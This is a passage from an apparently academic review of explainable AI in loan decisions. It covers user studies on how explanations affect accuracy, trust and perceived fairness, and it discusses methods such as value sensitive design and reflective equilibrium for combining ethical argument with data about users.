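People cannot always tell which explanations help them, so designers cannot rely only on asking them. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, found a case where people's ratings of explanations did not match how much the explanations helped them. In their first study, 213 people judged whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. A *content* explanation discussed a claim's language, such as emotional wording, while a *social* explanation discussed its context, such as who had spread it. Some participants saw one kind, and some saw both, which either agreed ("aligned") or reached opposite verdicts ("misaligned").

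| Explanation | Correct judgments | Usefulness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, aligned | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, misaligned | 60.6% | 4.84 |

People rated misaligned explanations as significantly more useful than either kind of explanation alone. But people who saw misaligned explanations judged claims significantly worse than people who saw a single explanation, and not significantly better than people who saw none.

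The poor accuracy isn't surprising, because when two explanations reach opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. The high rating is harder to explain. Gong and colleagues suspected that people found whichever explanation supported their existing view helpful, but further analysis gave no strong evidence for this. People may also have valued seeing two sides, even though this didn't help them decide which was right. Each group rated only its own explanations, so the study doesn't show that anyone would choose the misaligned pair over a single explanation.

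A second study with 231 people suggests that conflicting explanations can do harm. When a social explanation contradicted an earlier content explanation, people judged 31.6% of COVID-19 claims correctly, compared with 47.7% in the group without explanations. For political claims, the figures were 29.3% and 56.5%. This time, the researchers didn't ask whether people found the explanations useful.

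*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares preferences with trust. A *contrastive* explanation gives the reason a system did one thing instead of another. If a robot uses its own staff card to fetch coffee from the kitchen, a full explanation of why it got that card lists six factors, including its preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. An explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card needs only two: the robot had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

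After exclusions, the analysis included 104 participants, who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios, preferred the full one in two, and showed no significant preference in the other two. Even so, people who had received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who had received full ones. Median trust ratings out of 5 were 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the robot, and 3.67 and 3.17 respectively for the drone.

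Neither kind of explanation was clearly better than none. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may lower confidence. The systems in the scenarios were trustworthy, so higher trust was appropriate, but the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would also have raised trust in a faulty drone. It also didn't measure reliance. The trust ratings were noisy, and Winikoff excluded 27 of 131 otherwise usable participants because their answers to a short trust question and a longer questionnaire differed too much.

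The choice of contrast may explain some of the mixed preferences. One explanation gave the robot's reason for turning a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. That is unhelpful to someone who had never thought of tossing it. A refused loan applicant usually contrasts the refusal with approval, but she might also wonder why the bank didn't offer her a smaller loan.

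*"Good" XAI Design* (Wang, Liu and Goel, 2025) examines how 87 members of the public responded to the properties that experts recommend for explanations. Participants valued comprehensibility most, and contrastivity may have negative effects overall. This was an early, exploratory study of everyday situations, so it doesn't refute Winikoff's finding on trust, but it suggests that the same form of explanation can help in one setting and not in another.

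Kim and colleagues warn that the same properties that make an explanation easy to follow and convincing may also lead people to accept wrong answers. An applicant who finds her refusal letter clear may not think to ask whether the income figure in it is correct.

### What people think drives their choices

People can also be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of work situations and asked in which they would rather have AI draft an email. The situations differed in urgency, writing effort, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by importance.

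On average, participants ranked urgency first. But across the 16 situations, how often they wanted help had a correlation of about zero with urgency and about 0.6 with effort. Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons they gave for individual choices, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to do the work".

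The gap is real but smaller than the headline result suggests. Urgency and effort were nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. A rule based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, and a rule based on the pattern of choices predicted 61.3%. The ranking-based rule exaggerated the small difference in ranks by giving urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%.

An average correlation of zero also doesn't prove that urgency was irrelevant to everyone, because opposite preferences can cancel out. Some people may want help with urgent emails to save time, while others may prefer to write those themselves because there is no time to fix a bad draft.

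Lai and colleagues describe the choices as revealed preferences, but participants never had to send an email, so both the rankings and the choices were answers to hypothetical questions. The study therefore shows a gap between what people say matters in general and what sways them in particular cases. The same gap could affect research on explanations, though the study didn't examine them. Applicants might rank detail as the most important quality of a refusal letter and still choose the shorter letter whenever they see two side by side. A choice experiment could detect this mismatch, which a rating survey would miss.

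### Explanations and perceived fairness

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested how fair 267 people found a fictional loan approval process after reading a description of it. The descriptions varied in whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision, and in whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

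Explanations made people feel that the bank informed applicants more fairly, and a right to contest decisions made the procedure seem fairer. Both perceptions contributed to how fair the process seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the size of the stakes mattered. Exploratory analyses suggested that people may feel they have little voice or influence even when they can appeal, and that oversight may make a process seem less consistent and more biased. If so, oversight might have made some people approve of the process more and others less.

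A later experiment by Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a different result for human involvement. They asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants saw a person working with an AI system as more able and more benevolent than the system alone, and perceived ability and integrity were associated with perceived fairness. One possible reason for the different results is that a person in the loan study stepped in only when the system's confidence was low, which may have seemed like weak oversight. Another is that the two studies concerned different kinds of decision.

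Both experiments changed what people read about a process, but not how fairly any real bank or city treated anyone. A bank could raise the same ratings by promising people they can appeal and then rejecting every appeal. Neither experiment therefore shows whether people's perceptions of fairness match how fairly they are treated.

Another experiment, reported in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025), tested this with a simulated shortlist of job candidates. The researchers varied how fair the algorithm was by their own measure and asked participants how fair it seemed. Perceived fairness and trust both rose with actual fairness, which suggests that people can recognize unfairness to some extent. But participants were more sensitive to differences at the fairer end of the scale, so their ratings may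 be least informative about the least fair systems. The result also doesn't show whether explanations help people distinguish fair systems from unfair ones.

Rasel and colleagues also describe a study of five explanation styles, in which perceived fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style. This can make a bank's average fairness rating misleading. Suppose approved applicants rate its fairness at 4.2 out of 5 and refused applicants at 2.6. If the bank approves 70 of 100 applicants instead of 50, its average rises from 3.4 to 3.7, even if its explanation letters and its treatment of each group stay the same.

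### What short online tasks leave out

Most of these experiments took place online with people who had little at stake. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, half of the participants finished within about 15 minutes, and everyone received $3.75. The setting seems to matter a great deal, since people opened sources in about 26% of cases in that experiment but in about 64% in the preliminary study, where they thought aloud while a researcher observed them. An officer might check more often than an online participant if a manager reviews his decisions, or less often if he has 30 files left at the end of the day.

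Short tasks also can't show how people change with practice. An officer who uses the same model for a year may learn where it goes wrong, or may stop reading its explanations after the first week. Kim and colleagues made their fictional model wrong half of the time so that they could study correct and incorrect answers equally well. Real lending models err less often, and people may find it harder to stay alert for rare mistakes.

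The experiments reveal even less about affected persons. A participant who imagines being refused a loan doesn't lose a house, and she has no file of her own to check for errors. Her responses also can't show whether an explanation would have led her to appeal, or whether its advice would have worked two years later.

A bank could learn more by randomly sending refused applicants one of two kinds of letter and tracking the applicants for two years. It could count how many found errors, appealed successfully or later got a loan. It could also recheck a random sample of files from both groups for errors nobody had noticed. Even then, it would learn nothing about people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

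## Methods for combining ethical argument with data about users

Suppose the bank runs its two-year trial. Among applicants whose files contain an error, 45% of those who get a long letter find the error, compared with 20% of those who get a short one. Using these figures to decide whether the bank owes applicants the long letter requires an ethical argument. Researchers, many of them in medical ethics and engineering, have proposed dozens of methods for combining such arguments with data. The methods differ in the step at which a fact about users can change the ethical conclusion, and in what justifies letting it do so.

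### How much authority to give the data

*A systematic review of empirical bioethics methodologies* (Davies, Ives and Dunn, 2015) describes four strategies, which Molewijk and colleagues had distinguished by where moral authority lies. The poll in which 70% of loan applicants don't want an explanation can illustrate them. Suppose a researcher starts with the theory that banks owe refused applicants reasons because applicants use those reasons to plan their lives.

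| What has authority | What the researcher could do with the poll |
|---|---|
| Moral theory alone | Check the theory's factual premise, for example by asking whether the 70% have no use for reasons in planning |
| Moral theory first, but data can refine it | Keep the duty but adjust it, for example so that banks must explain a refusal on request |
| Theory and data equally | Revise either the theory or her interpretation of the poll until they fit |
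| The particular case, without theory | Work out what this bank should do from what she learns about these applicants |

The first strategy is the easiest to justify, since anyone who relies on a factual premise has a reason to check it. But a researcher who uses data only to check premises may never discover that her theory left something out. The last strategy avoids this problem but relies on an unstated moral standard to cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The two middle strategies need an account of when data should override a theory.

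### Value sensitive design

*Value sensitive design* is a method for taking moral values into account while a technology is still being built. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed it, beginning in the 1990s. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, describe its three kinds of investigation, which a team can carry out in any order and repeat:

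- The *conceptual* investigation clarifies what the relevant values mean and how they might conflict.
- The *empirical* investigation finds out who the stakeholders are, what they value and how they understand and rank those values.
- The *technical* investigation examines which problems the existing technology raises for these values and how a new design could support them.

The method's official description, *About VSD*, distinguishes direct stakeholders from indirect ones, which roughly matches the difference between users and affected persons. A bank that followed the method would have to interview loan applicants as well as its loan officers. It would also have to distinguish its own values from its stakeholders' values, so if it values fast decisions, it shouldn't assume that applicants do too.

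Suppose the bank's team starts with the applicant's autonomy. In the conceptual investigation, the team decides that autonomy requires, among other things, that she can get mistakes about herself corrected. In the empirical investigation, it interviews refused applicants and learns that several share a letterbox with a partner who doesn't know about their debts. In the technical investigation, engineers find that the letter software can print the model's three most influential factors but not the figures in the applicant's file.

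To get from a value to something that engineers can build, van de Poel's *Design for values* uses a *values hierarchy*. Values are at the top, norms that make them more specific are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Adding a test gives the loan case four levels:

| Level | Loan case | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy, and after the interviews also privacy | A moral argument, or the discovery that another value is at stake |
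| Norm | An applicant can find and correct a wrong entry before it costs her the loan, without revealing her debts to others | An interest that the team had overlooked, such as the shared letterbox |
| Design requirement | The letter contains no figures but gives access to a private page that shows every recorded figure, its source and a way to dispute it | A failed test |
| Test | At least 80% of participants find and report an error planted in a file | Evidence that the test doesn't predict what real applicants do |

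The interviews changed the norm in this example, although no applicant had any special authority over the bank. They showed that a letter full of figures could harm people in a way the team already had reason to care about. The number of applicants with this problem hardly matters for recognizing it, but does matter for deciding how much the bank should spend on solving it.

A research finding can change a design requirement more directly. If only 58% of participants find the planted error, the private page falls short of the team's threshold, and the team might require an employee to phone each refused applicant and go through the figures. The team could instead lower the threshold to 55%. That would be an ethical decision, even if it looked like a technical adjustment, because it would accept that up to 45 of every 100 people with a wrong entry won't find it.

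According to van de Poel, the team should ask at each level whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value. Suppose 90% of participants find the error, but the bank's staff take four months to process a correction. The design passes its test, yet applicants still lose the loan. The team therefore needs a second test of how many justified corrections reach an officer in time.

A design that passes can also stop working later. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for closer inspection. The designers remove ethnicity and proxies for it, such as postal codes, but the network may still learn a biased rule that nobody intended or can easily see. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want teams to keep monitoring such systems while they are in use and redesign them when necessary. For the bank, this means repeating its tests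 whenever it retrains the model.

### Where the values come from

The team in the loan example started with autonomy, but a real team has to decide which values to consider. Friedman and colleagues proposed a list of 13 values for information systems, which includes privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability and courtesy but not explainability. Umbrello and van de Poel consider the list insufficient for AI and suggest starting from values chosen for AI, such as those of an EU expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

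Some designers reject such lists and prefer to ask stakeholders what they value. A list can omit something that matters in a particular case, as the bank's list might have omitted the shared letterbox. Interviews can also miss important values, because stakeholders may fail to put them into words or the team may overlook a whole group of stakeholders. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend using both methods. They also warn that what stakeholders value isn't always ethically important.

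Critics of value sensitive design have concentrated on this last point. Suppose the interviews show that applicants want mistakes corrected and their debts kept private, loan officers want to finish each file within 20 minutes, and managers want fewer complaints. Stakeholders value all of these, but the bank would be wrong to reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that the method lacks an ethical theory to distinguish what stakeholders value from what is right, and Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren made a similar criticism in 2018. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, a study of design experts' views, mentions the related complaints that designers may follow stakeholders' values without asking whether they should, and that they have no justification for putting one value before another. In *Values and Norms in sXAI*, Reijers and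 Alpsancar (2026) bring the debate to "social" explainable AI, in which people and systems work out explanations by interacting.

One reply is that good designers already do what the critics ask. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* says the approach aims at moral acceptability as well as social acceptance, so it scrutinizes stakeholders' values. That is the right aim, but designers need a standard for judging those values, and the critics are asking which standard to use.

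Van de Poel offers a partial standard. He accepts that stakeholders' values aren't enough, but he doesn't think designers can simply adopt a moral theory, because philosophers disagree about which theory is correct. He hopes instead for agreement on what counts as a proper argument, and he proposes a test. A property is a value for something in a given context if it gives people *some* reason to respond positively to that thing, even if other reasons outweigh it. For example, safety is a value for a car under this test, but being red probably isn't.

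In the bank's case, the test excludes a fall in complaints that comes from hiding the complaints form, since only the managers whose figures improve have a reason to welcome that. It doesn't exclude speed, because applicants also benefit from a quick decision. But it can't rank speed against the correction of mistakes, since people have some reason to want both, so it is a better answer to the first objection than to the second.

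Others have supplied an ethical theory. *Capability sensitive design* focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. By that standard, a formal right to dispute an entry is not enough if applicants who read poorly can't use it. Reijers and Gordijn (2019), in *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design*, start from virtues instead of values, so they might ask whether the bank's letters make its officers more honest or more evasive. Umbrello, in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, treats the value and virtue approaches as compatible.

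People who reject an ethical theory have no reason to accept the standard it gives designers. This is less of a problem when several theories agree. Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy, the capability approach and an ethics of honesty all imply that an applicant should be able to remove a stranger's debt from her file. They may disagree about whether the bank owes her an explanation she would never use. A team can work through its case under two or three theories and report which conclusions depend on the choice of theory.

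### When two values conflict

Van de Poel discusses a woman called Kathryn, whom doctors refused opioids because a program called NarxCare gave her a high risk score for misusing them. The score was probably based on medicine for her pets. A better explanation might have exposed the mistake, but it could also have revealed private information. Suppose a team is choosing between three designs for such a system and scores each from 1 to 5 on both values:

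| Design | Privacy | Explainability | Total if privacy counts 3 and explainability 2 | Total if privacy counts 2 and explainability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 | 19 |

The scores and the first set of weights come from van de Poel, who warns that such calculations aren't necessarily more objective than other methods. Swapping the weights makes A the worst design instead of the best. The team could run a choice experiment to find out which weights patients use, but would still need a reason to adopt them.

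The team can also reconsider what the values require. Privacy rules out most explanations of Kathryn's score if it means that nobody may collect personal information. But if it means that she must consent to the use of her information, she can have both privacy and an explanation, because she can agree to see and discuss her own prescriptions. Van de Poel thinks many conflicts are between specifications of values, not between the values themselves. He also sees a danger in this approach, because a team can make any conflict disappear by weakening one of the values.

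Some teams let stakeholders' reactions decide more directly. They try to avoid features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, called *value dams*, and to include features that many stakeholders support, called *value flows*. Avoiding dams can protect a minority, such as applicants with a secret debt. But letting applicants dispute entries would also be a dam if a few loan officers strongly opposed it. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people with different standpoints negotiate such conflicts. It places values in a circle, with privacy opposite explainability, to make the conflicts easier to see. Negotiation brings out objections that engineers would miss. But its result also depends on bargaining power, and refused applicants, who rarely know one another, have little of it.

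### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls described a way to justify moral principles without first proving a moral theory. He outlined it in 1951 and named it *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her *considered judgments*, which are the moral judgments she makes calmly, with the relevant knowledge and without standing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and she continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

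In the loan case, the process might go like this:

1. A researcher judges that it is wrong to refuse an applicant because of a stranger's debt without telling her about the debt.
2. She proposes the principle that banks must tell every refused applicant exactly why they refused her.
3. She then considers a man who forged his payslips. Telling him exactly how the bank noticed would help him forge better ones, and she judges that the bank doesn't owe him this.
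4. She revises the principle. Banks must give full reasons unless these would help someone deceive them, in which case an independent reviewer must see the reasons.
5. She learns from experiments that people often accept a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. She adds that banks must also check the data themselves, because a letter alone won't protect people.

The first four steps are a search for a *narrow* equilibrium between judgments and principles. In 1979, Norman Daniels defended a *wide* equilibrium, which also includes background theories, such as those about what people are like and what role morality plays in society. The fifth step adds a fact of this kind, which changes the conclusion because the principle was supposed to protect applicants and the experiments suggest that it wouldn't.

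In other versions, users' moral judgments also count as data. Davies and colleagues describe one by van Delden and van Thiel that includes stakeholders' moral intuitions, and one by de Vries and van Leeuwen that includes other people's moral experiences alongside the researcher's own judgments. Using moral judgments as data is harder to justify than using facts about how people read letters. The best reason to do it is that a researcher who has never been refused a loan may not understand what a refusal does to someone. Being the researcher also doesn't make her intuitions more reliable than other people's.

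Stakeholders' judgments can't simply overrule the researcher's either. Suppose loan officers say that it is fine to withhold reasons, and refused applicants say that it is humiliating. Both groups have a stake in the answer, so Rawls's conditions, applied strictly, would exclude the people who know most about the matter. A researcher could separate their experience from their verdict. She would accept the applicants' account of how a refusal without reasons feels, and the officers' account of how often giving reasons leads to a dispute. Then she could share both accounts with people who are neither officers nor applicants and ask whether they find withholding reasons acceptable.

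### What stops it from systematizing prejudice

Critics such as Richard Brandt and Peter Singer have objected that a person who makes her moral judgments consistent may only be making her prejudices consistent. For example, officers at every branch of a bank might feel that appeals from a certain poor district don't deserve much attention. This feeling fits the principle that a bank should spend its effort where it expects the most profit, so the officers would have reached an equilibrium that preserves their prejudice against the district.

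Several safeguards make this less likely. The officers' judgment doesn't qualify as a considered one, because ignoring the appeals saves them work. Daniels also required that the background theories have support apart from the judgments they are meant to justify, so the officers' low opinion of the district can't count as independent evidence about it. The bank could recheck a random sample of refused applications and find that files from the district contain as many errors as files from elsewhere. The researcher also has to be willing to give up any judgment, including one that everyone she knows shares.

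The safeguards aren't a guarantee. If the files from the district had contained fewer errors, that fact would have supported the officers' position. The objection to ignoring the appeals would then rest on the principle that a bank should judge a person's case on its own merits, not by her neighbours. Two careful researchers might give this principle different weights and reach different equilibria.

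Jonathan Ives's method of *reflexive balancing* tries to deal with this by giving certain "boundary" principles extra weight at the start. Davies and colleagues compare such a principle to a null hypothesis in statistics, which stands until somebody produces good evidence against it. A principle against discrimination could therefore stand even if 50 officers said in interviews that they disliked it. The researcher must still justify the principle in the end, or the method would only protect the researcher's prejudices.

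### Who draws the conclusion

Davies and colleagues searched for methods that use data about people's values, attitudes and experiences to reach ethical conclusions. They found 32 methods in 33 publications and placed 22 in two groups. In *dialogical* methods, researchers and participants analyse the problem and reach the conclusion together. In *consultative* methods, researchers ask participants about their views and experiences, then reach the conclusion on their own. Three other methods combine the two approaches or could take either form, and seven fit neither group.

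Suppose a team wants to know whether a bank should list every factor in its refusal letters. With a dialogical approach, the team would bring applicants, officers and a facilitator together until they agreed on an answer, which would be the study's result. With a consultative approach, the team would interview the same people separately, compare what they said with arguments about autonomy and fairness, and publish a recommendation that some interviewees might reject.

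The two kinds of method usually have different justifications. Dialogical methods rely on *consensus*, either because people who come to understand one another's situation are thought to see the right solution, or because a fair democratic procedure makes the result legitimate, as with citizens' juries. Consultative methods more often rely on *coherence*, meaning that the conclusion fits the relevant principles, facts and experiences. A typical failure of dialogical methods is that applicants may agree with the officers because the officers talk more confidently. With consultative methods, a researcher may typically go wrong by reaching coherence through giving less weight to the interviews that don't fit.

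The choice also affects how widely a conclusion applies. If 12 people at one branch agree on a letter, their agreement is a good reason for that branch to use it, but a weak reason for a bank in another country to do so. A principle that the researcher defends by argument can apply more widely if the argument doesn't depend on local facts.

In their review, Davies and colleagues counted 18 consultative methods and 4 dialogical ones. Five of the 18 use wide reflective equilibrium and five seek some other kind of coherence. In the remaining eight, the reviewers could identify only a non-specific "thinking-through". Four of these eight put data before theory, one puts theory before data and three give them equal weight. The reviewers welcome variety, but they point out that readers have no shared standard for judging the quality of such studies.

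### Researchers who could not say how they did it

What researchers do may differ from published methods. In *The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative*, Wangmo, Provoost and Mihailov (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in bioethics and related fields about how they connect data with ethical conclusions. Several described going back and forth between the two, which one called "kind of the reflective equilibrium thing." But they rarely mentioned coherence, a willingness to revise principles or the need to screen moral intuitions for bias, which distinguish reflective equilibrium from merely thinking about the data.

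Others relied on collaboration between ethicists and social scientists, with no set method for reaching a joint conclusion. A third group held that facts and norms are inseparable from the start of a project. Wangmo and colleagues thought some of these researchers were mistaken about their own work, which looked purely empirical or purely theoretical. One interviewee compared the process to "a particular opaque A.I." that takes in data and produces a conclusion.

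Some interviewees defended the vagueness because they thought that ethical reasoning needs creativity and that a fixed procedure would limit it. Wangmo and colleagues partly agree, but warn that an indeterminate method makes it easy to decide first and justify the decision afterwards.

The study's sample wasn't representative, and only one interviewee was mainly a theoretical ethicist. The interviews averaged about an hour, and the interviewers didn't ask people to go through a particular paper step by step. People can also reason well but explain their reasoning badly, like an investor who spots promising companies but can't say clearly how. The interviews therefore show that a reader often couldn't check the interviewees' conclusions, but not that any of those conclusions were wrong. Being unable to check a conclusion matters more when it is a recommendation to a whole industry than when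 it is one investor's choice.

### The Paderborn project

Philosophers and empirical researchers have worked together on explainable AI at Paderborn University in Germany, as part of the research centre TRR 318. Alpsancar and colleagues, who argue that explanations have only instrumental value, are a philosopher, a media scholar and two psychologists. Their paper examines both users' needs and ethical demands, and criticizes how researchers discuss each.

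TRR 318's *Project B06* describes the centre's ethics project, which aims to distinguish the ethical requirements for explanations from users' requirements, since the two may differ. One concern is that explanations could manipulate users or win acceptance for a technology that is ethically or legally unacceptable. *Unpacking the purposes of explainable AI* (Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi, 2024) distinguishes the question of when an explanation is ethically obligatory from the question of when it helps a particular person for a particular purpose. An explanation has to be judged in light of both answers. Giving reasons for refusing a loan, for example, falls under the first question if it makes the decision contestable, even if a particular applicant finds the reasons unhelpful.

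The plan gave the ethics team authority over the framework. The team would apply it to other projects in the centre, explain how design decisions reconciled ethical considerations with users' requirements, and make recommendations, leaving the final decision to whoever builds the system. The plan doesn't specify what should happen if, for example, psychologists found that users did better with an explanation that the philosophers considered manipulative.

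In the first phase, the team concluded that existing techniques don't adequately account for the variety of purposes and contexts for which people need explanations. The second phase, which began in January 2026, therefore looks at organisations as well as individual users. It will study scenarios from medicine, education and policing, according to the Heinz Nixdorf Institute's *Ethics and Normativity of Explainable AI*. This change is sensible because even an excellent refusal letter achieves little if nobody at the bank has time to handle the replies.

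In this phase, media scholars will clarify the organisational context, and philosophers will work out how explainable AI affects virtues of knowledge and citizenship, according to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*. The team will then combine both results into a revised form of value sensitive design. The interviewed bioethicists found this step hard to describe, so the project will be most useful to others if it records which findings changed which norms, and why.

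### What a joint study should state in advance

European researchers in empirical bioethics have agreed on some standards for combining ethical argument with data. As Wangmo and colleagues report, a study should state how the researchers chose their theoretical position, explain and justify their method of integration, and be transparent about how they carried it out. But a team could meet all three standards after seeing its results, so it also has to commit to these choices beforehand to guard against convenient justifications.

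The minimum follows from the ways in which the methods above can go wrong. A team that doesn't say which ethical premises are fixed can drop one when it becomes expensive. If it doesn't say which premises depend on data, nobody knows what the study is testing. And if it doesn't say what result would change the specification, it can call any result a success. For the bank's private page, the team could write:

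| Premise | Status | Result that would change the specification |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant with a wrong entry in her file must have a real chance to get it corrected in time | Fixed for this study | None, though a moral argument could lead to a different study |
| Applicants who see their recorded figures can find errors | Depends on data | If fewer than 80% find the planted error, an employee phones every refused applicant |
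| The page works for people who rarely use computers | Depends on data | If their rate is more than 10 points below everyone else's, the bank offers them an appointment at a branch |
| Applicants prefer to see the largest debts first | Depends on data | If most prefer another order and find errors equally well with it, the bank uses that order |

A survey can change only the last row. Even if most applicants said they didn't want to see their figures, the first premise would stand, because the team has stated that it doesn't depend on what applicants want. Readers who disagree can see which premise to dispute.

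The team should give a reason for its threshold. It might choose 80% because it expects the bank's second clerk to catch most of the remaining errors, a claim that someone should check. The team should also state how it will account for chance. If 164 of 200 participants find the error, the rate is 82%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 77% to 87%. To be fairly sure that the true rate exceeds 80%, the team would need about 170 successes.

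The team cannot settle everything at the start. Nobody had thought of the shared letterbox before the interviews, and under a rigid plan, the team would have had to ignore it. The team can therefore do its open-ended interviews first, then write down its premises and thresholds before running the test. If something new turns up during the test, the team should report the result under the original plan and explain any change separately.

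It should also name the person who decides when the ethicist and the empirical researchers disagree, and say what would count as failure of the whole project. If none of the page, the phone calls and the appointments gives applicants a real chance to correct their files, the fixed premise implies that the bank should not refuse people on the basis of those files until it finds a method that does.

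## When stated preferences and ethical standards disagree

Suppose the bank surveys its refused applicants and 60% say they don't want to see the figures in their files. The team has already decided that anyone with a wrong entry must have a real chance to correct it, whatever a survey finds. But ignoring the result would be careless. The applicants may not know that files contain errors. The question may have made the task sound tedious, or they may have learned from experience that banks never correct anything. They may also have a good argument, for instance that finding the bank's errors is the bank's job. The bank should respond differently to each of these reasons, and the 60% figure doesn't show which ones the applicants had.

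### When people ask for less than they are owed

A survey experiment can separate some of these explanations. Researchers could divide refused applicants into four groups at random and ask whether they want to see their figures. These results are invented:

| What the group gets | Want to see their figures |
|---|---|
| The original question | 40% |
| A plainer version of the question | 44% |
| The original question, after learning how often wrong entries cause refusals | 48% |
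| The same information, plus a month's use of a service that corrects errors within a week | 75% |

Wording and missing information explain little of the change. Most of it comes from using a service that works, which suggests that many applicants had given up on getting errors corrected. If the information alone had raised the share to 75%, it would be more likely that they hadn't known about the errors.

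If nothing changes the answers, the researchers should ask applicants for their reasons. Some might say they would rather have a second clerk check every file. That is an argument about the best remedy, and it might show that the team has chosen the wrong standard. Others might say that people with debts don't deserve the effort. That is a moral disagreement, which more data about files wouldn't settle.

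### When people ask for more than is justified

A strong desire doesn't always carry much moral weight. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection of essays on whether societies should maximize welfare, Sen and Williams (1982) imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. His stronger desire matters less because it concerns her reading, not his. An applicant who wants to know exactly why her neighbour got a loan is in a similar position, since the answer would reveal the neighbour's finances.

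Her request may still have a legitimate purpose. She may suspect that the bank favours her neighbour's religion and know no other way to check. Researchers could offer applicants another way, such as the results of an independent test for discrimination, and see what they still want. Suppose 90% ask for the bank's complete scoring rules, and only 30% still do after seeing the test results. Most of those who asked probably wanted reassurance that the bank was fair. If the share stays near 90%, applicants may distrust the tester or want the rules for another reason, and the researchers need to ask them why.

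The bank may also be mistaken. If it keeps its rules secret to stop applicants from cheating, it should be able to explain how they would cheat. If it can't, the applicants' request to see the rules was reasonable.

### When people prefer a misleading explanation

In the misinformation experiments described earlier, people gave high ratings to pairs of explanations that didn't help them judge claims correctly. This doesn't mean they wanted to be wrong. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi argues that people want real success and real affection, even if an illusion of them would feel exactly the same. If he is right, an applicant who likes a friendly but misleading letter likes it because she believes it.

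Researchers can test this by asking applicants to choose between a friendly letter and an accurate one, then to choose again after learning how many people spotted a planted error using each letter. Those who switch had a mistaken preference. Those who stay with the friendly letter may care most about its tone, and the bank could write an accurate letter in the same tone. If some still prefer the misleading letter, Harsanyi's claim doesn't hold for them.

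A misleading explanation can be harmful even if following it seems to have no downside. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin makes this point about medical treatments that rarely work. Even if such a treatment can't worsen a patient's health, she may put her other plans on hold while she waits for the result. Similarly, a refused applicant who follows doubtful advice to save another $10,000 may go two years without looking for a cheaper home or another lender. A study of explanations should therefore record what people gave up to follow them.

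### When people say one thing and choose another

Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who decides after careful thought to quit, but seldom manages to resist the drug. Harsanyi accepts the decision as the addict's real preference, at least if there are signs that it is serious, such as seeking medical help. By this reasoning, an applicant who says in a survey that explanations matter to her but never opens one may really want them. But Harsanyi also calls some preferences "spurious", including those that people profess because they seem fashionable or sophisticated, and the preference she stated could be one of these.

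The bank could find out by making the explanation easier to get. It might print the explanation on the first page for some applicants, put it behind a password for others, and offer a third group a phone call at a time they choose. If 10% read it behind the password and 65% read it on the first page, the password was the main obstacle. If hardly anyone reads it in either place and nearly everyone declines the call, the survey probably overstated the demand.

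Even if few applicants use an explanation when they receive it, the bank may still owe them one. An applicant may not need the explanation until another lender refuses her a year later.

### When people disagree with one another

An average can hide disagreement when people use the same word to mean different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words how a language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular value, requested by 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people used "truthfulness" to mean claims with sources, some used it to mean the opinions of experts, and some wanted unpopular views. A model that relied on experts would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

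Many respondents also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. This suggests a simple way to resolve some disagreements about explanations. If half of the bank's applicants want a short letter and half want a long one, the bank can send everyone the short letter and give the long one to anyone who asks.

The answers were about language models in general and averaged only 40 words. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers by value agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study is therefore better evidence that people mean different things than of how common each meaning is.

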